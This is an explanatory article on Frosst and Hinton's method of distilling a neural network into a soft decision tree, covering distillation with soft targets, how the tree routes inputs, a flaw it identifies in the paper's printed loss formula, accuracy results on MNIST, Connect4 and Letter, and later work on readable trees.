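# Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree: Frosst and Hinton's Method for Readable Classifiers

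## Why train a decision tree on a neural network's answers

A soft decision tree is a classifier, a program that takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and gives a probability for each class in a fixed list, here the digits 0 to 9. It branches like an ordinary decision tree, except that each branching point sends the input left or right with some probability instead of with certainty. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, proposed training such a tree on a neural network's predictions and then using the tree in place of the network. Deep neural networks usually classify new cases more accurately than trees do, but it is very hard for a person to follow how they reach an answer. A tree reaches its answer through a short sequence of decisions that a person can follow. The method is meant to give this more readable model some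 of the network's accuracy.

Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton were at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, when they wrote the paper. Their manuscript is dated July 2017, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv that November. CEUR-WS published it in 2018 in *Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and ML 2017*, the proceedings of a workshop held in Bari, Italy, on 16 and 17 November 2017.

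### Hidden units and distributed representations

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. The first layer receives the input, such as the 784 pixel brightness values of a small greyscale image of a digit, and the last layer gives the class probabilities. Each unit in between, called a hidden unit, multiplies the outputs of the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. Training adjusts all the weights together until the network's outputs fit the labels of the training examples, without anyone specifying what each hidden unit should do.

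A layer represents an input as a pattern of activations across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many different inputs. Frosst and Hinton attribute to this distributed representation both the ability of deep networks to generalise, that is, to do well on cases outside the training set, and the difficulty of understanding them. One can work out which pixels activate a unit in the first hidden layer, and which classes a unit in the last hidden layer makes more likely. Units in the middle layers are harder to interpret because they are far from both the pixels and the classes.

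A hidden unit's effect also depends on the other units in its layer. Suppose a unit in the next layer becomes active whenever at least two of the units A, B and C are active. If B and C are both inactive or both active, switching A on has no effect on that unit, so A matters only when exactly one of them is active. We therefore can't say what A does without knowing the states of B and C, and real layers can have hundreds or thousands of units with graded activations. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, cite research suggesting that meaning in a network's higher layers lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in single units. This casts doubt on the common practice of interpreting a unit by searching for the input that activates it most.

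Frosst and Hinton also point out that a deep network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak statistical regularities, and that nothing in the network distinguishes the regularities that hold in general from accidents of the training sample. This difficulty would remain even if someone could describe every unit.

### Ordinary decision trees

An ordinary, or hard, decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. A tree for diagnosing heart disease might start, at its root, by testing whether the patient is older than 55. It might then test blood pressure in older patients and cholesterol in younger ones, and so on down to a leaf, an end point that holds an answer. The tests along a patient's path explain the diagnosis. A full tree with eight levels contains 255 tests, but each patient goes through only eight, and each test applies to the input itself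 rather than to learned features that a reader would have to decode.

A decision tree's weakness comes from the way it is usually built. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, starts with all the training examples at the root and looks for the feature and threshold that split them into the two most uniform groups. It then repeats the search inside each group without revising earlier splits. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001) observe in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression* that every split tends to make the remaining problem simpler but leaves fewer examples to solve it with.

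MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. In a tree with eight levels of tests, the root test uses all of them, while the 128 tests on the bottom row get fewer than 470 each on average. With so few images and 784 pixels to choose from, some pixel is likely to separate the classes by chance. A split on that pixel overfits, meaning that it fits the training images but fails on new ones. Each further level halves the average number of images per test, so Frosst and Hinton conclude that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth.

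Shortage of data is only part of the problem. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) attribute the low accuracy of hard trees to weak expressivity, because a tree of moderate depth can draw only crude boundaries between classes when each test involves a single feature. More data would not fix this, but a soft tree might, because each of its branching points weighs all the input values at once.

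### Distillation and soft targets

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress large networks, or ensembles of them, into small ones that run fast and need little computation. They attributed earlier neglect of the idea to people's tendency to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the model could change form and keep the knowledge. They instead identified the knowledge with the mapping from inputs to outputs, which a model of another form could also compute.

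An image of a 3 ordinarily has the label "3", which gives that digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. A trained network given the same image might assign 0.90 to 3, 0.09 to 8 and 0.01 to the remaining eight digits together. These probabilities are called a soft target when they are used as a training label. They also show that this particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8, perhaps because its open ends nearly close, and not much like any other digit.

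The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, shows how the addition reaches the student. For target probabilities $T_k$ and student probabilities $q_k$ it is

$$-\sum_k T_k \log q_k .$$

Suppose two student models both assign a probability of 0.90 to the digit 3. The first puts 0.09 on 8 and 0.01 on the other eight digits combined, while the second puts 0.01 on 8 and 0.09 on the rest. Under the plain label, both incur a penalty of about 0.11, because every term except the one for 3 vanishes. Under the soft target, counting the other eight digits as one class, the penalties are about 0.36 and 0.53, so training pushes the second student towards the teacher's probabilities, which reflect which digits resemble each other.

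A very confident teacher spoils this. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a 2 to which the network assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. The ratio is informative, but numbers so close to zero hardly affect the penalty. Their remedy is to divide the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

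$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

If we ignore the other seven digits, a temperature of 5 raises the probability of a 3 to about 0.06 and that of a 7 to about 0.015, which are large enough to affect the student's training. The student trains at the same temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. Hinton and colleagues got even better results by adding a lightly weighted penalty for missing the true label.

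*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that without such softening, the targets from a very accurate and confident teacher start to look like ordinary labels, which defeats the purpose of distillation. Frosst and Hinton do not mention raising the temperature for their teachers. They describe their targets for the digit task only as a composite of the true labels and the network's predictions, so it is unclear how soft those targets were.

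There is strong evidence that soft targets carry a lot of information, at least between networks. In the 2015 experiments, a small network trained on plain MNIST labels made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets of a larger network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still correctly classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, although its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the larger network gave that digit on images of other digits. Increasing the student's overall bias toward answering "3" raised its accuracy on threes to 98.6%, but they chose the size of the increase using the test set, which makes the result look better than it should.

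A speech experiment applies more directly to a tree's lower nodes, which have few examples to learn from. *Dark knowledge*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, reports that a model trained on 3% of the data reached 57.0% accuracy with soft targets and peaked at 44.5% without them. The model that supplied the targets reached 58.9%. Soft targets make each example constrain the student more, so the student can learn from fewer examples. All these students were neural networks, however, and a tree may not be able to learn as much from soft targets.

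### The case for replacing the network

Because hidden units are hard to interpret, Frosst and Hinton decide that "it seems wise to abandon" the attempt to explain a network's classifications through them. This is a judgement about where effort will be useful, and a reader could accept all they say about distributed representations and still reject it. The method depends only on people finding a tree easier to read than a network.

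Frosst and Hinton then adopt the view that a network's knowledge is its mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, hidden units are just one way to compute the mapping, and a tree can imitate it even though it works differently. The tree makes a sequence of decisions, each directly on the input, instead of building features out of other features as a network does. A tree of manageable size may not be able to imitate a given network closely, and Frosst and Hinton acknowledge that it may perform somewhat worse.

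The network can also make up for the tree's shortage of training examples. Labels are often harder to get than the data itself, so the network can label plentiful unlabelled data to produce a much larger training set. Where there is no unlabelled data, Frosst and Hinton suggest that a generative model, which learns to produce examples resembling its training data, could supply synthetic inputs for the network to label. They report no experiment with either approach. Their results come from the fallback method of distilling with soft targets and no extra data.

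Finally, the tree is deployed instead of the network, which sets the proposal apart from much work on explaining AI. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish transparent models, such as decision trees, which people can inspect directly, from explanations after the fact, such as a simple surrogate used to explain a complex model that stays in use. Frosst and Hinton's tree is meant to be transparent in this sense. The path through it explains the decision because the tree made the decision. The case for deploying the tree does not depend on whether it also reveals anything about how the network worked.

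### Forerunners

The idea of copying a network into a tree was already two decades old when Frosst and Hinton used it. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik presented an algorithm called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They had also noticed that few training cases reach the lower nodes of a tree. TREPAN therefore generates artificial cases that satisfy all the tests above a given node and has the network classify them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 cases. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, TREPAN's trees reached 81.8% accuracy, against 71.0% for a standard tree algorithm and 84.5% for the networks. The trees gave the same answer as the network in 94.1% of test cases, a measure Craven and Shavlik called fidelity.

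TREPAN drew its artificial cases by modelling each feature separately. That may work for a table of medical readings, but an image whose pixels were drawn separately would look like noise. This is presumably why Frosst and Hinton, who worked with images, hoped to use generative models instead. Craven and Shavlik also had a different aim. They wanted a readable description of the network, and they used only its top answer as the label, without the other probabilities.

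Soft trees have a separate history. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1993; journal version 1994), Jordan and Jacobs described a tree whose branching points blend the outputs of small predictive models, the "experts", at its leaves. Their reason for making the splits soft was statistical. Hard splits do damage by cutting each region off from its neighbours' data, and soft splits reduce that damage by letting an example near a boundary influence the regions on both sides. In *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression* (1999), Suárez and Lutsko took a finished CART tree, softened its splits and tuned them all together with a rule similar to the one that trains neural networks. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko later presented another version and warned that a tree loses some readability when no single leaf is responsible for a prediction.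 In 2012, Ozan İrsoy and colleagues published another soft tree, in which each branching point weighs all the inputs.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces distillation to Cristian Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large ensemble and called this model compression. Frosst and Hinton cite the 2006 work, the 2015 distillation paper, and Jordan and Jacobs. They do not cite Craven and Shavlik or the earlier soft trees of Suárez and Lutsko and of İrsoy.

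All the parts were available by 2015, and Frosst and Hinton contributed a way of combining them. They simplified Jordan and Jacobs's tree by replacing each expert with a fixed list of class probabilities, which they jokingly call a "bigot" because it gives the same answer whatever the input. Every part of such a tree adjusts gradually, as a network's weights do, so the tree can learn directly from soft targets. They say they chose this type of tree to make distillation easy. Unlike Craven and Shavlik, who had extracted a tree to describe a network, they distilled one to use in the network's place.

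## How the soft tree works, how it is trained and how accurate it is

### From the input to a leaf

A soft decision tree consists of inner nodes, which route the input, and leaves, which hold the answers. Each inner node $i$ has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, a list with one weight for every input value, and one further number $b_i$, the bias. The node multiplies each input value by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias to get a score. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then turns the score into a probability. In Frosst and Hinton's tree, an input $\mathbf{x}$ takes the right branch at node $i$ with probability

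$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

and the left branch with probability $1 - p_i(\mathbf{x})$. A score of 0 gives an even split, and a large positive score makes the right branch nearly certain. Because the filter covers all 784 pixels of a digit, the node can separate the images along a slanted boundary.

The factor $\beta$, the inverse temperature, controls how firm the decisions are. A score of 0.5 sends the input right with probability 0.62 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.92 when $\beta$ is 5. Frosst and Hinton added it to avoid very soft decisions but do not give the value they used. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, sets it to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes weights of a given size produce firmer decisions, which changes how training proceeds.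 It does not let the tree represent anything new, because multiplying every weight and bias by 5 would have the same effect as setting $\beta$ to 5.

$\beta$ is different from the temperature $T$ that softens the teacher's probabilities in distillation. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019), for example, used a temperature of 4 to produce soft labels from a network trained on MNIST. $T$ is not used once the labels exist, while $\beta$ is part of the tree and acts at every inner node whenever the tree classifies something. Raising $\beta$ also sharpens probabilities, which is the opposite of what raising $T$ does.

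Each leaf $\ell$ stores one learned number $\phi^\ell_k$ for each class $k$ and converts these numbers into its leaf distribution with the softmax function:

$$Q^\ell_k = \frac{\exp(\phi^\ell_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\phi^\ell_{k'})}.$$

With two classes, stored values of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The input $\mathbf{x}$ does not appear in this formula, which is why Frosst and Hinton call the whole model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots". An image affects the prediction only through the routing. In a similar tree posted in 2018 by the GitHub user benoitdescamps, by contrast, each leaf applies its own weights to the input, which makes the leaf an expert in Jordan and Jacobs's sense.

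The probability of reaching a leaf, its path probability $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$, is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. Suppose a tree with two levels of decisions tells 3s from 8s. For one image, the probability of going right is 0.8 at the root, 0.7 at the root's right child and 0.4 at the root's left child.

| Leaf | Path probability | Probability of "3" stored at the leaf |
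|---|---|---|
| right, then right | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.9 |
| right, then left | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 |
| left, then right | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.5 |
| left, then left | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.1 |

The four path probabilities add up to 1. Each leaf gets a share of that probability, so the tree still needs a rule for producing one answer.

### Two ways to read out a prediction

One rule is to find the leaf with the greatest path probability and report its distribution. In the example that leaf is the first, and the tree gives "3" a probability of 0.90. The other rule is to average all the leaf distributions, weighted by their path probabilities:

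$$0.56 \times 0.9 + 0.24 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.1 = 0.604.$$

Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate than using the most probable leaf, though they give no figures for the difference. All the accuracy figures in their paper still refer to the most probable leaf, because its prediction is easier to explain. In a tree of depth 8, that prediction depends on the eight filters along the leaf's path and on which way the input went at each one. The average depends on all 255 filters in the tree, and each further level roughly doubles that number.

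The simpler explanation leaves out the other leaves. In the example, the tree gives "3" a probability of 0.90, but the leaf that supplies this number has a path probability of only 0.56, and most of the remaining probability goes to leaves that favour "8". The two rules can also give different classes. If the root's right child went right with probability 0.51 instead of 0.7, the most probable leaf would still give "3" a probability of 0.90, but the average would fall to 0.498 and the tree's prediction under averaging would be "8". Such cases are rarer when the decisions are firm, because one leaf then has nearly all the probability.

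Taking the likelier branch at every node does not always lead to the most probable leaf. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (Ghods and Cook, 2019) describes the tree as working this way, sending an input right whenever $p_i$ is at least 0.5, which would use only one filter per level. Suppose the root goes right with probability 0.55, its right child goes right with probability 0.6 and its left child goes right with probability 0.9. Taking the likelier branch each time leads to a leaf with a path probability of 0.33, but going left and then right leads to one with 0.405. An explanation based on the second leaf has to include the less likely branch at the root.

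Later users of soft trees make predictions in different ways. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), which trains trees to model doctors' decisions, uses the most probable leaf, as Frosst and Hinton do. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) uses the weighted average and notes that this takes more computation than an ordinary tree's prediction because it requires every leaf. Yang averages the stored numbers $\phi$ and then applies the softmax, which would give "3" a probability of about 0.65 in the two-level example.

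### The loss function and a mistake in its printed form

CART chooses its splits one at a time, but Frosst and Hinton fix the size of the tree first and then adjust all the filters, biases and leaf values together. They use mini-batch gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Each step uses a small batch of training examples to calculate how a slight change in each number would affect a penalty called the loss, then moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

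The paper prints the loss for an input $\mathbf{x}$ with target distribution $T$ as

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\log\left(\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k\right).$$

This formula cannot be right, because its outer logarithm is taken of a negative number. Each $Q^\ell_k$ is a probability below 1, so its logarithm is negative, which makes the whole expression in the large brackets negative. In the two-level example, with a target of 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", the inner sums for the four leaves are about −0.33, −1.47, −0.69 and −2.08. Weighted by the path probabilities, they add up to about −0.84, which has no real logarithm.

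Frosst and Hinton's accompanying sentence describes a different quantity, the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability. Dropping the outer logarithm gives exactly that:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k ,$$

which comes to 0.84 in the example. Pace and colleagues print this version for their own trees, and the code by benoitdescamps also takes the logarithm inside each leaf and has no outer one. Ghods and Cook reproduce the faulty formula unchanged.

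Removing the inner logarithm would also give a usable loss, but for a plain label it would score the leaves' average prediction. If the label is "3", that loss is $-\log 0.604$, or about 0.50, whereas the path-weighted cross-entropy is about 0.78. The cross-entropy is higher because it penalizes the errors of every leaf that might receive the image, even when other leaves would correct them in an average. The path-weighted cross-entropy therefore suits a tree that takes its answer from a single leaf, and it agrees with the paper's wording.

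A public implementation by Martak, *distill nn tree*, does not settle the question. According to its README, the tree includes all details as stated in the paper, but the README does not mention the loss formula. Martak's trees learned to classify digits, which they could hardly have done with an undefined loss, so the code presumably departs from the printed formula. Any correction matters because others have built on this code, including Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), who used it for their own soft trees in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

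We can see how the path-weighted loss trains the tree by following its effect on the example. At a leaf, the slope of the loss with respect to a stored number is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi^\ell_k} = P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\,\big(Q^\ell_k - T_k\big),$$

so each leaf moves towards the target at a rate proportional to its path probability. The first leaf already matches the target and stays where it is. The second gives "3" only 0.2 and moves up. If the routing stopped changing, each leaf would settle at the average of all the training targets, with each example weighted by its probability of arriving there. The teacher's soft targets thus pass directly into the leaf distributions.

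Training adjusts an inner node by comparing the expected cross-entropy of its two subtrees. For the same image, this is about 0.67 in the root's right subtree and 1.53 in the left. Training therefore changes the root's filter and bias so that this image and similar ones are more likely to go right.

### Keeping both branches in use

This comparison can fail early in training. The signal that reaches a filter includes the factor $\beta p_i(1-p_i)$, the slope of the sigmoid. With $\beta$ at 1, the factor is 0.21 when a node goes right with probability 0.7, but only 0.001 when it goes right with probability 0.999. A node that sends almost everything to one side can therefore barely change, and the leaves on the other side receive too little weight to learn much. Frosst and Hinton report that their trees tended to get stuck on such plateaus.

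They therefore added a penalty for uneven use of the branches. For each inner node, they compute the average probability of going right, weighting every example $\mathbf{x}_n$ by the probability $P^i(\mathbf{x}_n)$ that it reaches the node at all:

$$\alpha_i = \sum_n p_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\,\frac{P^i(\mathbf{x}_n)}{\sum_m P^i(\mathbf{x}_m)}.$$

The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even split and the actual one, added up over the inner nodes and multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the user sets before training:

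$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[\,0.5\log\alpha_i + 0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\,\big].$$

Before multiplication by $\lambda$, a node contributes 0.69 to the penalty when its average split is even and 2.31 when it is 99 to 1. A node can route every image with near certainty and still incur the minimum penalty if it sends half of them right and half left, because its $\alpha_i$ is then 0.5.

An even split may be the wrong goal lower in the tree. A node just above the leaves might receive many 3s and only a few 8s, and forcing an even split would mix the classes. Frosst and Hinton got better test accuracy when they made the penalty's strength proportional to $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the node's depth. If the root has depth 0, each node in the bottom row of inner nodes in a tree of depth 8 gets 1/128 of the root's strength. That row has 128 nodes, so the total weight is the same at every level.

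The split also gets harder to measure further down. In a batch of 128 images, a node in that bottom row receives on average the equivalent of one image. An $\alpha_i$ computed from that batch would be a poor estimate of the node's usual behaviour, and the penalty might push the node away from a good decision. Frosst and Hinton therefore use a running average over past batches, in which older batches gradually lose weight. The time window grows exponentially with depth, so deeper nodes draw on more batches. They say that this and the weaker penalty at depth together gave much better test accuracy, again without figures. *distill nn tree* also uses moving averages, which are especially important there because Martak trained on batches of only four images.

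### Accuracy on three datasets

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on MNIST and two datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Connect4 contains positions from the board game of that name, and the model predicts whether the first player will win, lose or tie. Letter describes images of capital letters by simple numerical attributes, and the tree receives these attributes instead of the images. The last column of the table shows the share of the accuracy gap between the undistilled tree and the teacher that distillation closed.

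| Dataset | Tree depth | Tree trained on true labels | Distilled tree | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given | unknown |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |

On MNIST the teacher was a network with two convolutional layers, which look for small local patterns across the image, followed by an ordinary layer. On the 10,000 test images, distillation reduced the tree's errors from 555 to 324, while the network made 79. The distilled tree closed about half the gap but still made four times as many errors as the network it was meant to replace. The small neural network in the 2015 distillation experiments closed about 91% of the gap to its teacher, so the tree seems to be a less capable student, although the teachers and training methods differed. Ghods and Cook's survey lists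 a random forest, which combines the votes of many hard trees, at a 3.21% error rate on MNIST, almost the same as the distilled tree's 3.24%. The survey lists only the undistilled soft tree, at 5.55%.

Frosst and Hinton report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unknown how much the result varies between training runs, which start from different random weights. The choice of test images cannot explain the 2.3-point gain, because with 10,000 images it would move an accuracy near 95% by only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The wording "at most 94.45%" suggests that the undistilled figure was the best of several attempts. Frosst and Hinton also justify their penalty settings by the effect on test accuracy and mention no separate validation data, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic. More recent work on soft trees accounts better for variation between runs. Yang, for example,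 reports averages over five random starts.

Two public implementations offer a rough check on the paper's MNIST results. xuyxu's *Soft Decision Tree* describes no teacher network and reports 94.15% accuracy at depth 5 and 94.38% at depth 7, close to the paper's 94.45%. Both figures are the best test accuracies seen during training, so they are slightly inflated. Martak's *distill nn tree* is the more useful check because it includes distillation. At depth 4, the tree reached 80.88% when trained on true labels and 90.71% when trained on the soft labels of a network that scored 99.29%, so distillation closed 53% of the gap between the tree and the network.

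Martak's gain of almost ten points is much larger than Frosst and Hinton's, but it started from a low accuracy. Martak's undistilled tree scored 13 points below xuyxu's depth-5 tree, and one extra level of decisions seems unlikely to account for that gap. Martak did not search exhaustively for good training settings, and training in batches of four may have hurt accuracy. Soft targets might therefore be making up for poor training as well as adding information, and their benefit will depend on how well the undistilled tree was tuned.

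The Connect4 result shows that part of the accuracy comes from the soft tree itself. Frosst and Hinton compare their soft tree with trees that Norouzi and colleagues had trained by gradient descent, which reached 76.50% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20. The soft tree beat both without distillation, and distillation added another two points. This fits İrsoy and colleagues' observation, cited in *Variational Boosted Soft Trees*, that a shallow soft tree can match a deep hard one. Without the teacher network's accuracy, however, we can't tell how close the distilled tree came to matching it.

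Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, tested soft trees without distillation on seven medical datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data five times. The study measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Soft trees of depth 3 averaged 0.87, and hard trees of the same depth averaged 0.83. Logistic regression, which applies a single filter and a sigmoid to the whole problem, averaged 0.88. On small tables like these, the soft tree improves on an ordinary tree but has no advantage over a simpler model that people can also inspect.

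Letter is the least favourable of Frosst and Hinton's three cases. The teacher, an ensemble of networks, had an error rate of 4.1%, and the distilled tree had an error rate of 19%. A tree of depth 9 has 512 leaves for 26 letters, so a shortage of leaves is not the obvious cause. Perhaps nine weighted sums of the raw attributes are too few to separate the letters, or perhaps training failed to find good filters. A deeper tree might help if nine sums are too few, but it would leave fewer examples for each of the lower nodes, and Frosst and Hinton say that soft trees start to overfit at a smaller total number of parameters than neural networks do. Dahlin and colleagues had this problem when they trained soft trees to imitate a network steering a simulated car up a hill. Agreement with the network peaked at depth 5 and then declined, even with 167,085 training examples. Frosst and Hinton had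 suggested using the teacher to label much more data for this reason, and Letter would have been a good dataset to try it on.

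## Can people read the tree, and what does readability cost?

Frosst and Hinton accept a less accurate model to get decisions that people can follow. They explain a prediction by listing the filters on the path from the root to the most probable leaf and the branch taken at each one. How much this explains depends on how well people can interpret the filters.

### Reading two filters

Frosst and Hinton show an example tree of depth 4 trained on MNIST. They draw each filter as a picture, with each weight at its pixel's position, and mark the likely digits along each branch. At the rightmost inner node, only 3 and 8 are still likely. The filter there responds to ink in the two areas where extra strokes would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8.

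The filter that separates 3 from 8 appears in only some explanations, and it is easy to read because people already know how those digits differ. The root's filter, which is part of every explanation, has to divide ten digits into two groups, and people may have no name for the difference between the groups. Describing the filter for 3 and 8 in words also simplifies its calculation. The filter adds up weighted pixels, so a thick stroke across one gap can raise the score as much as thin strokes across both.

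Frosst and Hinton report that the root filter of their Connect4 tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They conclude that splitting these games first helped the tree because the two types progress so differently. The filter can show where the pieces matter, but the explanation for the split is a conjecture. One could test it by comparing how the two types of game develop, or by retraining the tree from other random weights to see whether the same split returns. Frosst and Hinton report neither check. They also report no test with human readers, so both interpretations are their own.

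### How long a short explanation is

The table shows how many numbers an explanation of an MNIST prediction contains, leaving out the biases.

| Explanation | Decisions | Weights or thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| One path in a hard tree of depth 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One path in a soft tree of depth 4 | 4 | 3,136 |
| One path in a soft tree of depth 8 | 8 | 6,272 |
| Average over all leaves of a soft tree of depth 8 | 255 | 199,920 |

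A path through the soft tree has only eight decisions, but computing them takes 6,272 multiplications, which nobody will do by hand, whereas a person can check eight thresholds in a minute. The reader of a soft tree looks at eight pictures instead. The tree that Frosst and Hinton draw in full has 15 filters. The one that reached 96.76% was twice as deep and had 255 filters, and they give no accuracy for the smaller tree.

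The eight filters also don't always show why the tree chose this leaf over the others. If the leaf's path probability is above 0.5, they are enough, because no other leaf can have a higher probability. If it is 0.3, the reader has to check filters on other paths to confirm that no other leaf has a higher one.

Filters trained on MNIST are easy to view as pictures because each pixel has a single brightness value, so each filter makes one greyscale image. The digits are also centred and similar in size, so a given position means much the same thing from one image to the next. Frosst and Hinton say they concentrated on spatial data "for the sake of visualization", and they show no filters for Letter, their one non-spatial dataset.

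The columns in a table of patient records have no spatial arrangement that would let readers view the tree's weights as an image. The weights also depend on the units, so a weight for age in years is not comparable with one for cholesterol until both are on a common scale. When two columns carry nearly the same information, training can divide the weight between them in many ways with little effect on the predictions.

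Colour photographs have a layout, but a bird can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size, so a weight at a fixed position does not correspond to a beak or a wing. Each filter would also be much larger, with 150,528 weights for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image.

A defender of the soft tree can reply that one weighted sum per node is still much easier to inspect than a stack of hidden layers. Brightening a pixel by a given amount always changes a node's score by the same amount, whereas its effect on a unit deep inside a network depends on the other pixels. The node's score splits exactly into one contribution per pixel, so a reader can see which parts of the image pushed it toward the right branch.

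Frosst and Hinton also compare their tree with two ways of explaining a network. One searches for an input that strongly activates a chosen unit, but this finds only one of many inputs that might activate it equally. The other fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a particular case, and needs a new model for every region of interest. The tree's filters are the same for all inputs, and the tree itself uses them to classify.

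This reply is convincing for a single node but weaker for a whole path, because the same pixel can have a different weight at each of the eight nodes, and whether a node matters depends on the branches taken above it. The tree is easier to inspect than the network, but a person who inspects it may still not understand its decisions. Later researchers have tried to make trees and similar models easier to read, more accurate, or both, and each approach involves a trade-off.

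### Simplifying the splits

The most direct remedy is to return to tests that a person can carry out. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) describes soft trees as closer to tree-shaped neural networks and calls their interpretability "much weaker" than that of standard trees. Its method keeps ordinary hard splits on single features. It chooses them much as CART does, but uses labels that mix the true class with the teacher's probabilities, in a proportion tuned for each dataset.

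On MNIST, this gave accuracies between 88.2% and 88.6%, depending on the teacher, compared with 87.55% for an ordinary tree and 98.3% to 99.5% for the teachers. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree reached 94.45% without any teacher, so on images, using a filter over all the pixels seems to improve accuracy far more than soft labels do. The hard trees were not easy to read either, since they had more than 5,000 nodes, and a reader may learn less from a test of one pixel's brightness than from a picture of a filter.

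The method did better on tabular data. With a random forest as the teacher, accuracy on Adult, a dataset with two classes and 14 features, rose from 81.86% to 86.18%, and the number of rules (paths from root to leaf) fell from 3,941 to 1,122. 1,122 rules are still far too many to read, although each prediction uses only one.

On the Letter dataset, the soft tree's weighted sums made individual decisions harder to read than an ordinary tree's simpler tests, without making the tree more accurate. An ordinary tree reached 85.65% in these experiments and a rectified one 86.15%, while Frosst and Hinton's distilled soft tree reached 81.0%. But the two papers may have divided the data differently, and the ordinary tree had 1,383 leaves, compared with the soft tree's 512.

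Another approach is to train a soft tree first and simplify it afterwards. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, did this for a model that decides each year whether to maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace the steel girders of a bridge. They first tried soft trees on artificial data with two input features and four classes. A soft tree with 63 inner nodes reached 90.35%, and a neural network with about as many parameters reached 97.80%. They judged both to have little or no interpretability. Each filter in this tree had only two weights, one per input, so large filters cannot have made it hard to read. The tree averages over all its leaves, so every prediction involves all 63 inner nodes.

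For the bridge problem, they trained a soft tree by trial and error in a simulation, without a teacher. During training they gradually made its decisions firmer, and they added a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. They then replaced each soft decision with a hard one. Finally they removed nodes whose weights had almost vanished, cut branches that no input could reach and merged neighbouring leaves that gave the same answer. A tree that started with 11 levels shrank to a single decision:

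$$\text{repair if } 5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0, \text{ otherwise maintain.}$$

Here $s_1$ is the share of the girders in the best of four condition states and $s_2$ the share in the second best. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the rule amounts to repairing whenever less than about 70% is in the best state. Its average lifetime cost in the simulation was 1,594 units, against 1,577 for the full soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network, so the readable rule was about 3.5% more expensive than the network. This is the best result of the kind described here, but the problem had only four inputs and evidently a very simple near-optimal policy, whereas a single weighted sum could not tell ten digits apart.

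### Keeping a network inside the tree

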